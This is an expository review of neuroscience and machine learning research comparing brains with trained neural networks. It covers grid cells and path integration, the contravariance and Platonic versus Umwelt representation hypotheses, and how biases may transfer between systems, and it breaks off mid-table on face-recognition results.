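The simplest code for a corridor with 15 positions, numbered 0 to 14, uses 15 place cells, each of which fires at one position. Another code uses two modules. The first has three cells, each firing at every third position, and the second has five cells, each firing at every fifth. At position 7, cell 1 of the first module fires because 7 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, and cell 2 of the second fires because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. This gives position 7 the code (1, 2). Each of the 15 positions has a different code, so eight cells are enough.

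| Position | Module of period 3 | Module of period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

One step forward from (1, 2) gives (2, 3), which is position 8. In each module, activity moves to the next cell, or from the last cell back to the first. The same rule works everywhere in the corridor, and each module updates without information from the other.

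A less orderly code could mark more positions. Eight cells form 28 pairs, so they could mark 28 positions if any pair could stand for any position. But then one active cell would not determine which cell comes next, and the brain would have to learn a separate rule for every pair. If each cell must always activate the same next cell, eight cells can mark at most 15 positions before the pattern repeats, and periods of 3 and 5 reach that maximum.

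The modular code has drawbacks. Suppose another cell should fire only at position 7, and it sums the activity of the two cells that are active there. The sum is 2 at position 7, but it is 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 10, 12 and 13, where one of those two cells is active. The extra cell therefore needs a threshold above 1, which makes the decoding nonlinear. A small error in one module can also cause a large error in the estimated position. If the first module moves one cell too far, (1, 2) becomes (2, 2), and the estimate jumps from position 7 to position 2.

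In the leading model of this process, the continuous attractor network, the heading-tuned partners do the updating. The network's connections hold a bump of activity in place until a movement signal pushes it along. In the corridor, cell 1 of a module would excite a partner that fires only when the animal is moving forward, and the partner would excite cell 2. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections between the two kinds of cell in the entorhinal cortex, estimated from the timing of their firing, have this shifted pattern. A circuit in the fruit fly that tracks heading works on the same principle.

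### When grid cells are the best code

Dorrell and Whittington argue that efficient coding, which Olshausen and Field used to explain edge filters, is not enough to explain grid cells, because grid cells are not the most efficient code for position. All the cells in a module fail to distinguish the same sets of positions, and a code that broke this symmetry would usually do better. Some efficient-coding models do produce hexagonal lattices, but within a group the lattices have two orientations 30 degrees apart, which recordings don't show. The lattices line up only when the model must also path-integrate.

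In the review, the demand for path integration takes the form of an equation. Let g(x) be the list of all the cells' activities at position x. For every possible step Δx, there has to be one table of weights, W, that gives the right next state wherever the animal is:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every x

In the corridor, the table for a step forward is the rule that moves each module's activity along by one cell.

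Dorrell and Whittington then searched numerically for the best code with and without this demand. They also varied how the objective scores a pair of positions. A linear objective keeps rewarding the code for separating two positions that are already easy to tell apart. The nonlinear objective uses a penalty for each pair,

exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

which is close to zero once the two codes are well over a distance σ apart, so the remaining effort goes to positions that are still easy to confuse. These objectives correspond roughly to whether the rest of the brain reads position linearly or nonlinearly.

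| Number of neurons | Decoding | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Linear or nonlinear | Place cells | Place cells |
| Few | Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Few | Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

"Many" means more neurons than positions to distinguish, so each position can have its own cell. The rodent pattern of several modules is best only when neurons are scarce, decoding is nonlinear and the code has to support path integration. These results also assume that activity can't be negative, and Dorrell and Whittington had proposed the nonlinear objective themselves in earlier work. Still, the corridor shows why the result is plausible without assuming any particular objective.

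### Networks trained to track position

*Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) was the first paper to report grid-like units in a network trained to navigate. The network had 100 recurrently connected units. At each step it received the simulated animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's coordinates. Training also penalised high activity and large input and output weights.

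Some units developed several firing fields on a regular lattice. Others fired along walls or in parallel bands, as some rodent cells also do. The wall-related units appeared before the grid-like ones, roughly the order in which the corresponding cells mature in young rats. But the lattice was closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas and mostly rectangular in square ones, whereas rats usually have hexagonal grids even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei suggested that the laboratory rats had probably spent time in enclosures of other shapes, and that a rat raised in a single square box might develop a square grid.

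Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind published *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* in the same year. They trained a larger network to predict the activity of simulated place cells from its movements, and used it in an agent that navigated virtual environments. Grid-like units appeared in a layer trained with dropout, which switches off many units at random during training. Ben Sorscher and colleagues later raised the concern that these units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Researchers usually measure how grid-like a cell is with a grid score, which is high when the cell's firing pattern matches itself after being rotated by 60 or 120 degrees but not by 30, 90 or 150. An irregular pattern can get a fairly high score by chance, especially if it has few blobs.

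Sorscher and colleagues produced much cleaner hexagons in work published in 2019 and 2023. Their network had 4,096 recurrent units whose activity could not go below zero. It received a starting position and a series of velocities and had to predict the activity of 512 simulated place cells at each step. The resulting grid cells formed a single module with aligned axes, so this design reproduced the first two features on Dorrell and Whittington's list.

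### The dispute over the place-cell targets

The simulated place cells did not have the simple bell-shaped fields that fit most real ones best. Each was a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a bump twice as wide, which leaves a peak surrounded by a shallow trough. This turns out to matter a great deal. Any firing pattern can be broken down into waves, and the strength of the waves with spatial frequency k in each kind of target is proportional to

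Gaussian: exp(−σ²k²/2)

difference of Gaussians: exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−2σ²k²)

where σ is the width of the narrow bump. The first is strongest at k = 0 and fades from there. The second is zero at k = 0 and peaks when k is close to 1/σ, so it favours waves of one particular spacing. A network that has to rebuild such targets economically will concentrate on that spacing. Combining waves of a single spacing in a square room tends to give a square lattice, and the ban on negative activity turns it into a hexagonal one.

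Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete criticized this approach in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They argued that grid cells appear under only a small share of possible design choices and, above all, that the cells depend on the difference-of-Gaussians targets. Sorscher and colleagues replied, in *When and Why Grid Cells Appear or Not in Trained Path Integrators*, that their theory explains why grid cells appear in some networks and not in others. Schaeffer and colleagues published two further rebuttals.

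Dorrell and Whittington, who had members of both camps read drafts of their review, don't think the narrow range of settings is a decisive problem, since the brain could use the settings that work. They are more concerned about the place cells used as targets. Many choices of place cell that are more realistic don't produce grid cells in this framework, and nobody has evidence that the brain's grid cells depend on place cells of the special kind that do.

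The narrow range of settings weakens the argument from convergence more than it weakens Sorscher's theory. One working setting is enough to show that the brain could get grid cells this way. But convergence means that similar demands produce the likeness between network and brain. If researchers who already know what a grid cell looks like choose the one target that favours a single spacing, part of the likeness comes from their choice, and that part is closer to copying than to convergence.

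### Grid cells without those targets

Later models show that other routes lead to grid cells. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, used ordinary bell-shaped place cells as targets. They rescaled the velocity input so that a short step of a given length always changes the network's activity by the same amount, whatever its direction:

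‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖

Hexagonal lattices then emerged in several types of network. But Xu and colleagues divided the units into modules beforehand, so their result doesn't explain the third feature.

Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution. One is from their earlier paper with other colleagues, *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022). The other is a network that the critics Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete published with others in 2023. Both models use the nonlinear objective and let the movement determine the recurrent weights, as in the W(Δx) term of the equation above, so velocity never acts on the position code through heading-tuned cells.

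Two papers from the spring of 2026 return to more standard networks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, let each unit keep part of its activity from one step to the next. This gave more regular lattices and more accurate position estimates than the standard version. Their targets were still differences of two bumps, with widths of 20 and 40 centimetres, so the main objection applies here too.

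The network in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) has no information about place cells or coordinates. It receives a noisy, partly masked set of sensory signals, along with its turning and speed, and has to predict the full set of signals at the next step. Half of its 2,048 units receive this input directly, and the rest receive signals only from other units. After training, the main network had 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like ones, most of them among the units without direct input. The place-like units appeared first, as place cells do in young rodents.

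This is the best evidence so far that grid cells can emerge without hand-made targets, but the grid cells are fragile. Over ten runs from different random starts, the number of grid-like units averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units barely changed. The count also depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering the required grid score from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the main network's count from 58 to 542. Only one module appeared. When Wang and colleagues removed all movement information, grid-like units still emerged, presumably because the network could infer its movement from the changing signals.

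They compare their objective with the next-token prediction used to train language models. But their simulated signals change smoothly from place to place, and text has no obvious equivalent of a continuous space to move through.

### How the networks update their position

The dispute over targets was mostly about whether grid cells appear. The argument from convergence depends more on what the cells do, which researchers can test by removing them.

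Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained Sorscher's network to navigate in three environments. They looked for groups of units whose joint activity forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The activity of a module of real grid cells has this shape because it returns to its starting state when the animal moves one lattice spacing in either of two directions. They found 604 units that formed a torus, but these mostly resembled band cells, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor. Only 56 of them were among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, fewer than the roughly 89 expected by chance.

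Schøyen and colleagues then silenced units a few at a time and measured the network's position error after 20 steps. Silencing units with high grid scores raised the error about as much as silencing units at random, while silencing band-like units raised it far more. When 200 band-like units were silenced, the torus broke down and the network lost nearly all its ability to path-integrate. Dorrell and Whittington report that Markus Pettersen and colleagues also found a network of this type that could track its position without its grid cells.

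Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, traced the flow of information by cutting the connections between groups of units. Velocity signals went to the band cells first, the band and grid cells then jointly integrated them, and the grid cells output the location. The band cells come first in both this account and Schøyen and colleagues', but the grid cells do more here than Schøyen and colleagues' results suggest.

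A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Suppose one group of band cells keeps track of how far the animal has gone in one direction, and another group does the same for a direction 60 degrees away. Each stores its distance as a phase, φ₁ or φ₂, which goes back to zero after every stripe. A step only requires adding the right amount to each phase, so the two-dimensional problem becomes two one-dimensional ones. A hexagonal grid then follows from the two phases:

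grid activity = cos φ₁ + cos φ₂ + cos(φ₂ − φ₁)

The last term is a third set of stripes, turned another 60 degrees, and the sum is highest where all three sets cross. A unit that computes this sum fires in a perfect hexagonal pattern but does none of the integrating, so φ₁ and φ₂ would still be correct if the network lost that unit.

In the continuous attractor model of the brain, by contrast, grid cells hold the position estimate and cells tuned to heading update it, so silencing the grid cells would destroy the estimate. Some of Cueva and Wei's grid-like units were also tuned to direction, which looks like the fourth feature, but Dorrell and Whittington say nobody has reported a trained network that uses such cells to update its position estimate.

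The experiments on animals fit this contrast. Disrupting grid cells made Gil's mice worse at path integration, while silencing the units with the best grids did Schøyen's network no special harm. The two interventions aren't perfectly matched, because removing a receptor from living tissue can have undetected effects, and a network with 4,096 units may have many spare units. The network results also come from Sorscher's settings, so the doubts about the targets apply to them too.

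The brain's procedure isn't settled either. Rodents have band-like cells, though Cueva and Wei note that the bands are less clear than in their model. Chu and colleagues propose that such cells feed the grid cells in the brain too. If they are right, the two procedures are much more alike than they now seem. The connections measured between grid cells and heading-tuned cells are evidence against this proposal, and Dorrell and Whittington treat the mismatch as an open puzzle.

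The resemblance between networks and brains may go further in one dimension. Kononov, Tiselko and colleagues (2025), in *Population coding and self-organized ring attractors in recurrent neural networks*, trained a network to track a position on a ring. Part of the network formed a ring attractor that held the position, as the fly's heading circuit does, and a second group of units organised itself differently. To show that the network and the fly use the same procedure, researchers would still have to check whether the second group moves the bump of activity around the ring the way the fly's neurons do.

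### Shared code, different procedure

At the computational level, grid cells are better evidence than edge filters of what problem a system solves, because in Dorrell and Whittington's comparison, modules of shifted copies are the best code only when the system has to path-integrate. But a system can path-integrate without grid cells. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network that does, though it cautions that this doesn't rule out a role for grid cells in the brain. Redman, Acosta and colleagues found that the code also changes with the task, with weaker grid cells and stronger border cells in networks that had to track several agents. Even where brain and network compute the same function, they do so for different reasons, since a rat has to find its way back to its nest and the network only has to reduce an error that researchers chose.

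The evidence for a shared representation is good for one module, whose cells share a hexagonal lattice at different shifts. It is weaker for several modules, because they have emerged only in models with the nonlinear objective. No model yet has all four features.

Wang and colleagues required their network to obey Dale's law, the regularity that real neurons mostly either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit them all. When they removed this constraint, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. Physical limits on how neurons connect may therefore be part of the reason brains have grid cells.

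The likeness does not extend to the procedure, at least in the standard networks that researchers have analyzed. Schøyen's network does not get lost without its grid cells, although someone who saw only the firing patterns of those cells and a rat's would probably predict that both the network and the rat would.

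## Does solving the same problem force the same solution?

The argument from convergence depends on a step from Marr's computational level to the algorithmic level. It holds that if brains and AI systems face the same problem, they should arrive at similar representations and procedures. This doesn't always happen. The networks that learned to add modulo 59 all learned the same task but differed measurably in how they added. But modular addition is a very small problem, and some researchers think that harder problems allow fewer solutions.

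### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this idea the contravariance principle: a harder problem has fewer workable solutions, so any two systems that solve it are more likely to be alike. Many networks could learn to tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into a thousand categories, so two systems that can sort the photographs should have more in common.

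Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. Task A therefore can't have more solutions than task B, and they call the principle a tautology. They value it mainly as advice to experimenters, who often study the brain with simplified tasks that many different systems could solve.

The tautology is only about the number of solutions, and a few solutions need not be similar. Every number from −10 to 10 satisfies |x| ≤ 10, but only −10 and 10 satisfy |x| = 10. The equation is the harder task by the definition above, yet its two solutions are as far apart as any two numbers in that range. A hard task might likewise have a handful of very different solutions. The definition also can't rank most pairs of tasks. A system that sorts photographs may be unable to find its way home, and vice versa, so neither task counts as harder.

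Cao and Yamins also caution that a brain structure may be widespread because an ancestor's genes and development made it easy to evolve, or because only one of several good solutions happened to arise. In those cases, there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on the task to resemble the brain. They expect similarity only in functionally relevant respects. For example, swimming fins evolved in several lineages and are alike in ways that matter for swimming, but they differ in other details.

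### Theorems for minimal networks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to state the principle mathematically. They compare two networks layer by layer and distinguish a loose match from a tight one. In a loose match, weighted sums can convert one network's activity into the other's. In a tight match, each unit has a counterpart whose activity is the same apart from scale.

A small example shows how a loose match can force a tight one. Suppose network A holds the numbers p and q in separate units, while network B holds p + q and p − q. Weighted sums convert either pair into the other, so the match is loose but not tight. Both networks then replace negative values with zero, as many networks do at every layer.

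| Input | Network A afterwards | Network B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, q = −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| p = 1, q = 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Network A now has the same activity for both inputs and network B doesn't, so no formula can get B's activity from A's. If two networks match loosely both before and after this step, the units whose cut-off matters to the task must already have matched one to one. The number of these units depends on the task. If a network of a given design needs at least 80 working units in a layer of 100 to solve it, then at least 80% of that layer must match one to one.

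Yamins and Nayebi also prove that two networks that match loosely at the final layer also do so at the earlier layers, except for rare combinations of weights. The proof assumes that the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units. If the result applied to a brain and a network, it would establish more than most comparisons do, because two systems that match at every stage come close to sharing a procedure.

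Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They suspect that brains are minimal because waste uses energy, but they leave it to future work to check this, and to check that training doesn't favour the exceptional weights. The backward theorem also assumes that the two systems already match at the final layer. Whether a person and a language model match there is a large part of the dispute.

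### Making the task harder

One can test the principle by varying a task's difficulty and seeing whether the solutions become more alike. Ann Huang and colleagues did this in *Measuring and controlling solution degeneracy across task-trained recurrent neural networks* (2025). Solution degeneracy is the extent to which networks trained on the same task end up with different solutions. Yamins and Nayebi report that in this study, networks that started from different random weights developed more similar dynamics (how their activity changes over time) on harder tasks, but their weights became more different.

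If we treat the dynamics as part of the algorithm and the weights as its implementation, harder tasks made the networks more alike at Marr's algorithmic level and less alike at the implementational level. This supports the contravariance principle at the algorithmic level, where the argument from convergence needs it. Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts the result, because many arrangements of weights can carry out the same computation. That explains why the weights can differ, but it doesn't obviously explain why they should differ more on harder tasks. The study also compared networks only with each other, so it doesn't show that a hard task would overcome the differences between a network and a brain.

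### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Contravariance is about systems that solve the same problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that networks trained on different tasks, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of things outside. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and better models supposedly recover more of the world that casts them.

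Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. First, each additional task rules out some representations, which is the contravariance principle. Second, larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency gets stronger with size, which would keep large models from settling on different, needlessly complicated solutions. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that task diversity is the key factor.

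For an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, Huh and colleagues offer a proof. They consider models that learn which things occur together. The similarity such a model assigns to two things, a and b, approaches the following quantity, give or take a constant:

log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

This measures how much more likely a becomes when b is nearby. Suppose lemons appear in 1% of all scenes but in 10% of scenes with a teapot. The ratio is 10 whether a model is trained on images of the scenes or on perfect descriptions of them, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarity between lemons and teapots.

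Real descriptions leave out information. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully convey a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey a belief in free speech. They suggest that the amount of information two models' inputs share limits how closely the models can agree. Consistent with this, language models matched vision models better when given more detailed captions.

Their main test used pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours, the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per picture, that would mean fewer than two in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is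 strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with a lot left to explain.

### How much of the convergence comes from the measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on similarity even if they have nothing in common. Part of the inflation comes from width, the number of units in a layer. When there are many units and few test images, some of one model's activity will correlate with some of the other's by luck. For several common measures, the score that luck alone produces grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of images. Neighbour overlap is much less affected. With k neighbours and n images, unrelated models score on average

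k / (n − 1)

which for 10 neighbours among 1,000 images is about 0.01, whatever the width.

Deeper models also have more chances to match by luck, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairings, so that a picture of a cat might go with the caption for a bridge, and recalculated the scores each time, including the choice of the best layer. They counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. The apparent convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared. Neighbour overlap remained, but the distances between neighbours no longer matched. So a vision model and a language model may both place cats nearer to dogs than to bridges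 but differ in how much nearer.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that convergence is limited to neighbours, and reports that larger-scale relations converge too. But it finds that convergence weakens substantially as the measure requires closer agreement on distances. Both papers find much less agreement on exact distances than on relations, though they disagree about how far the shared structure extends.

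Philosophers and theorists have also questioned what the agreement means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such correlations can't settle what an internal state stands for, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to take into account how systems use their representations in tasks. This seems right, since a model could place cats and dogs close together because the animals are alike or because people photograph both on sofas.

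### Comparing hundreds of models with brains

If brains share the Platonic representation, whatever moves models towards it should also move them towards brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses this reasoning to treat brain studies as a test of the hypothesis.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of this kind, compared 36 language models and 594 vision models with brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. The vision models received the same photographs, and the language models received captions. In both groups, better-performing models tended to have internal activity more like the brain's. The correlation between performance and alignment was 0.89 for language models, which were scored on reasoning and knowledge tests, and 0.53 for vision models, which were scored on how accurately they classified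 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Squaring these correlations shows that performance accounts for about 79% of the variation in alignment among the language models and 28% among the vision models.

The correlation of 0.89 measures how closely alignment follows performance across language models, not how brainlike the best ones are, and it could be just as high if every model were a poor match for the brain. The 36 language models belong to a few families, so they are not independent cases. Shen and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, one of the measures that width can inflate, and better language models are often wider. Their large number of images reduces the inflation, but the correlation needs recalculating with a correction like that of Gröger and colleagues before it can count as strong evidence.

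Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. In language models, alignment levelled off after about 10% of the training text, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their final values. In the middle layers, alignment declined somewhat after its early rise. The researchers suggest that brainlike representations may be a stepping stone to good performance. The timing is compatible with that, but it also fits a simpler account in which models quickly learn broad regularities that brains share, then spend most of training becoming more capable without becoming more brainlike.

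Bosch and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on vision by Linsley and colleagues, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, as evidence that improved performance doesn't necessarily bring better alignment with the brain. Shen and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because a correlation of 0.53 allows many accurate vision models to match the brain worse than less accurate ones do. A positive trend across 594 models, including weak ones, also doesn't establish that the trend continues among the best models, though Shen and colleagues think it does, with smaller gains.

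### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues think the surveys have found something real but that the Platonic hypothesis is the wrong interpretation of it. Their alternative, the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, is named after the Umwelt, the world as a particular organism perceives it. For example, bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that people can't see, but they don't see red. Under this hypothesis, two systems are alike only if their constraints overlap, including their senses, surroundings, possible actions, goals and energy supply.

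The two hypotheses imply opposite views of the differences between systems. If all good systems approach one best representation, the differences between them should mostly be errors with no particular pattern. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor where people have three, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Even among people, long experience with reading, cars or Pokémon may produce brain regions that others lack.

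They also point out that nearly all the models in these studies developed under human constraints. People took the photographs, chose the categories and based parts of the network designs on the brain. The performance tests also rely on human judgments. Vision models score well on ImageNet by matching the labels people gave, so a correlation between their scores and their similarity to human brains is partly a correlation between two measures of similarity to people. Both the Umwelt hypothesis and the Platonic hypothesis predict such a correlation.

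### Texture and shape

Bosch and colleagues' best-known example of a systematic difference is that most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture, while people rely more on shape. In ordinary photographs the two nearly always go together, since cat-shaped things have cat fur. A network that uses the fur can therefore sort the photographs about as well as one that uses the outline, and the difference becomes obvious only when texture and shape conflict.

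A defender of contravariance can say that sorting photographs was too easy, and that most of the texture-based solutions would fail if the task also included silhouettes, line drawings and misleading textures. On the Umwelt view, the networks are well adapted to still photographs, which differ from what a growing child sees. On the Platonic view, texture reliance is a shortcut that should disappear in larger models trained on more varied data.

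In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues reported partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision. Lu and colleagues reported in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) that a training diet modelled on human development leads networks to rely on shape. This fits the Umwelt hypothesis well, because changing the constraints changed the representation, but it doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, under which better data should also help. A sharper test would keep training on ordinary photographs and only enlarge the network. Humanlike reliance on shape from size alone would support the Platonic hypothesis, while continued reliance on texture at every size until the diet changed would favour the Umwelt hypothesis.

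### Systems more capable than people

The contravariance principle gives little support for expecting very capable AI to be humanlike, though people often read it that way. If one child adds small numbers on their fingers and two others add ten-digit numbers by writing them in columns, the two column-adders probably work in much the same way, because the harder task has fewer workable methods. That doesn't make them like the child who counts on fingers, who can't do the harder task. Under the same principle, AI systems that solve problems people can't should resemble one another. Their likeness to people depends on whether human methods are among the few that still work.

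The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that highly capable systems will resemble one another, even when they are trained on different tasks and data. They should resemble people too, but only in what human senses and brains can capture. Beyond that point, as a system modeled reality better, more of its model would have no human counterpart, and its overall similarity to a human brain could level off or fall.

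On the Umwelt hypothesis, systems don't all converge on the same representations as they become more capable. Bosch and colleagues think that a bee with a bigger brain and more data still wouldn't acquire human representations. An AI system trained on human text to do human work could therefore keep representations fairly similar to ours as it improved, while the representations of one that controlled a power grid from sensor readings might never have been similar. Bosch and colleagues also expect that if a huge model somehow combined every Umwelt, only parts of it would match any particular species.

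Experiments on existing networks could help separate the three views. Researchers could train one group of networks of increasing size on human photographs and categories, and another on, say, bat echoes and the tasks a bat faces. They would then measure similarity within and between the groups, correcting for network size.

| View | Similarity within a group | Similarity between the groups |
|---|---|---|
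| Contravariance | Rises as the task gets harder | No clear prediction |
| Platonic | Rises with size and data | Also rises, up to the information the inputs share |
| Umwelt | High, because the constraints match | Stays limited to what the constraints share, such as solid obstacles |

The comparison between groups matters most, and researchers have collected little evidence on it. Bosch and colleagues list smell and echolocation among the senses that alignment studies have barely explored.

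## Which level an inference about biases needs

A bias is a systematic departure of judgement or perception from a stated standard of correctness. If the standard is the ideal solution to a problem, the fact that a person and an AI system solve the same problem gives no reason to expect the same bias in both. Two archers may aim at the same target, but whether both miss to the left depends on their bows and technique.

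Ku and colleagues include the ideal solution in the computational level and use departures from it to find behaviour that must be explained at another level. That works for many biases, but the ideal solution itself produces some errors, because the best guess from poor evidence can differ systematically from the truth. The level that two systems must share therefore depends on what produces the bias.

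### Three kinds of bias

An optimal bias is the best response to a problem, given how common the possible answers are and how noisy the evidence is. Suppose someone has to name animals too blurred to identify, on a street where cats greatly outnumber foxes. If they always guess "cat", they will be wrong about every fox but make fewer mistakes overall than someone who sometimes guesses "fox".

A procedural bias comes from a shortcut. A shopper who estimates a bill by ignoring the cents will nearly always guess too low.

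A physical bias comes from the parts a system is made of. After staring at a red patch, people see a greenish tint on a white wall, partly because some of the light-sensitive cells in their eyes have become less responsive.

| Kind of bias | What a second system must share | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The goal, how common each answer is, and the noise in the evidence | Computational, if the description includes all three |
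| Procedural | The shortcut, and the conditions for using it | Algorithmic |
| Physical | The parts, or other parts that impose the same limit | Implementation |

These kinds of bias can overlap. A shortcut may be worth taking only because the system's components are slow, and a blurred image could result from fog or from the observer's own eyes.

### Rational and resource-rational analysis

Rational analysis, which John Anderson developed around 1990, is a way to find optimal biases. The researcher starts with the kind of description that McCoy and colleagues borrowed from Anderson, making as few assumptions as possible about the system's computing limits. The researcher then works out the best behaviour under those conditions, compares it with what people do, and revises the description if the two disagree. If people's errors match the best behaviour, faulty reasoning isn't needed to explain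 them.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths extended this in 2020 with resource-rational analysis, which also accounts for the operations available to a system and the time and effort each one takes. The best procedure is then the one with the best results after deducting for that time and effort. A shortcut can be rational in this sense even though its answers are worse than the ideal solution.

One example is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just heard, even if it is irrelevant. According to one explanation, people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon. Suppose the right answer is 50 and each step of thought halves the remaining error. Someone who starts at 80 moves to 65 and then 57.5, while someone who starts at 20 moves to 35 and then 42.5. If both stop there, their answers differ by 15. Stopping there is sensible if a third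 step would take more effort than the extra accuracy is worth.

A machine could follow the same procedure using almost no time or computation per step. After ten steps from each starting point, its two answers would differ by only about 0.06. So we can predict that two systems with the same procedure will share a bias only if they stop after about the same number of steps.

### The same problem with less noise

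Optimal biases look like the easiest kind to transfer, since they follow from the problem. But their size depends on the noise. Suppose the apples in an orchard weigh 100 grams on average, with a variance of 100. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical apple is about 10 grams off.) A scale gives a reading of 120 grams for one apple. If the weights and the scale's errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

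estimate = 100 + w × (120 − 100)

w = variance of the weights / (variance of the weights + variance of the noise)

With a noise variance of 100, w is 0.5 and the best estimate is 110 grams. A better instrument that averages nine independent readings reduces the noise variance to about 11. If the average is again 120 grams, w is 0.9 and the best estimate is 118 grams.

Apples that really weigh 120 grams therefore get an average estimate of 110 from the first instrument and 118 from the second. Underestimating heavy apples and overestimating light ones is worth accepting because it reduces the average error over the whole orchard. With the noisy scale, the squared error averages 50, whereas taking each reading at face value would give 100.

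Both instruments solve the same problem optimally with the same prior (the expectation about weights before weighing), but one has five times the bias of the other because its hardware is noisier. If a digital system has less internal noise than a brain, we should expect its optimal biases to be smaller, all else being equal. Noise in the environment, however, can affect both systems. Fog blurs the road for a driver and for a car's camera, so a bias that comes from fog is more likely to appear in both.

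Even the direction of a bias can depend on where the noise is. When people judge the tilt of a line, their answers are sometimes biased towards vertical and horizontal, the most common orientations, and sometimes away from them. *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* describes a Bayesian account in which noise in the image biases answers more strongly towards these orientations, while noise in the neurons biases them away.

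*Efficient Coding in Visual Working Memory Accounts for Stimulus-Specific Variations in Recall* attributes this seemingly irrational push to how the brain allocates its neurons. More neurons respond to orientations near vertical, so when a line is tilted slightly clockwise, the brain can rule out vertical more confidently than it can rule out a somewhat larger tilt. The estimate then drifts towards the diagonal. The apple formula can't produce this effect because it assumes the same noise at every weight. A network would need both the same prior and a similar allocation of units to have the same bias.

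### Faces that are upside down or unfamiliar

People are much worse at recognising faces when the faces are upside down, and somewhat worse with faces from races they have less experience of. Psychologists call these the inversion effect and the other-race effect, and long took them as signs that the brain processes faces differently from other objects.

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, tested whether the task of recognising faces could explain both effects. Convolutional networks trained to tell people apart showed both. Networks trained to recognise objects showed neither, even when they were also trained to detect faces and had the same amount of experience with faces. A network trained to distinguish cars did worse on upside-down cars, and networks trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones. These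 results favour an explanation based on the problem and the data, since the same kind of network gained or lost the bias when its training changed.

Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, measured how the effects grow. They trained 1,224 networks of one design on photographs of White adults, varying the number of people and the number of pictures per person. They then tested the networks on new pairs of pictures. A network's score is the chance that it rates a pair showing one person as more alike than a pair showing two different people, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

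| Training pictures | Advantage for White over Asian faces | Advantage for upright over inverted faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.175 | 0.180 |

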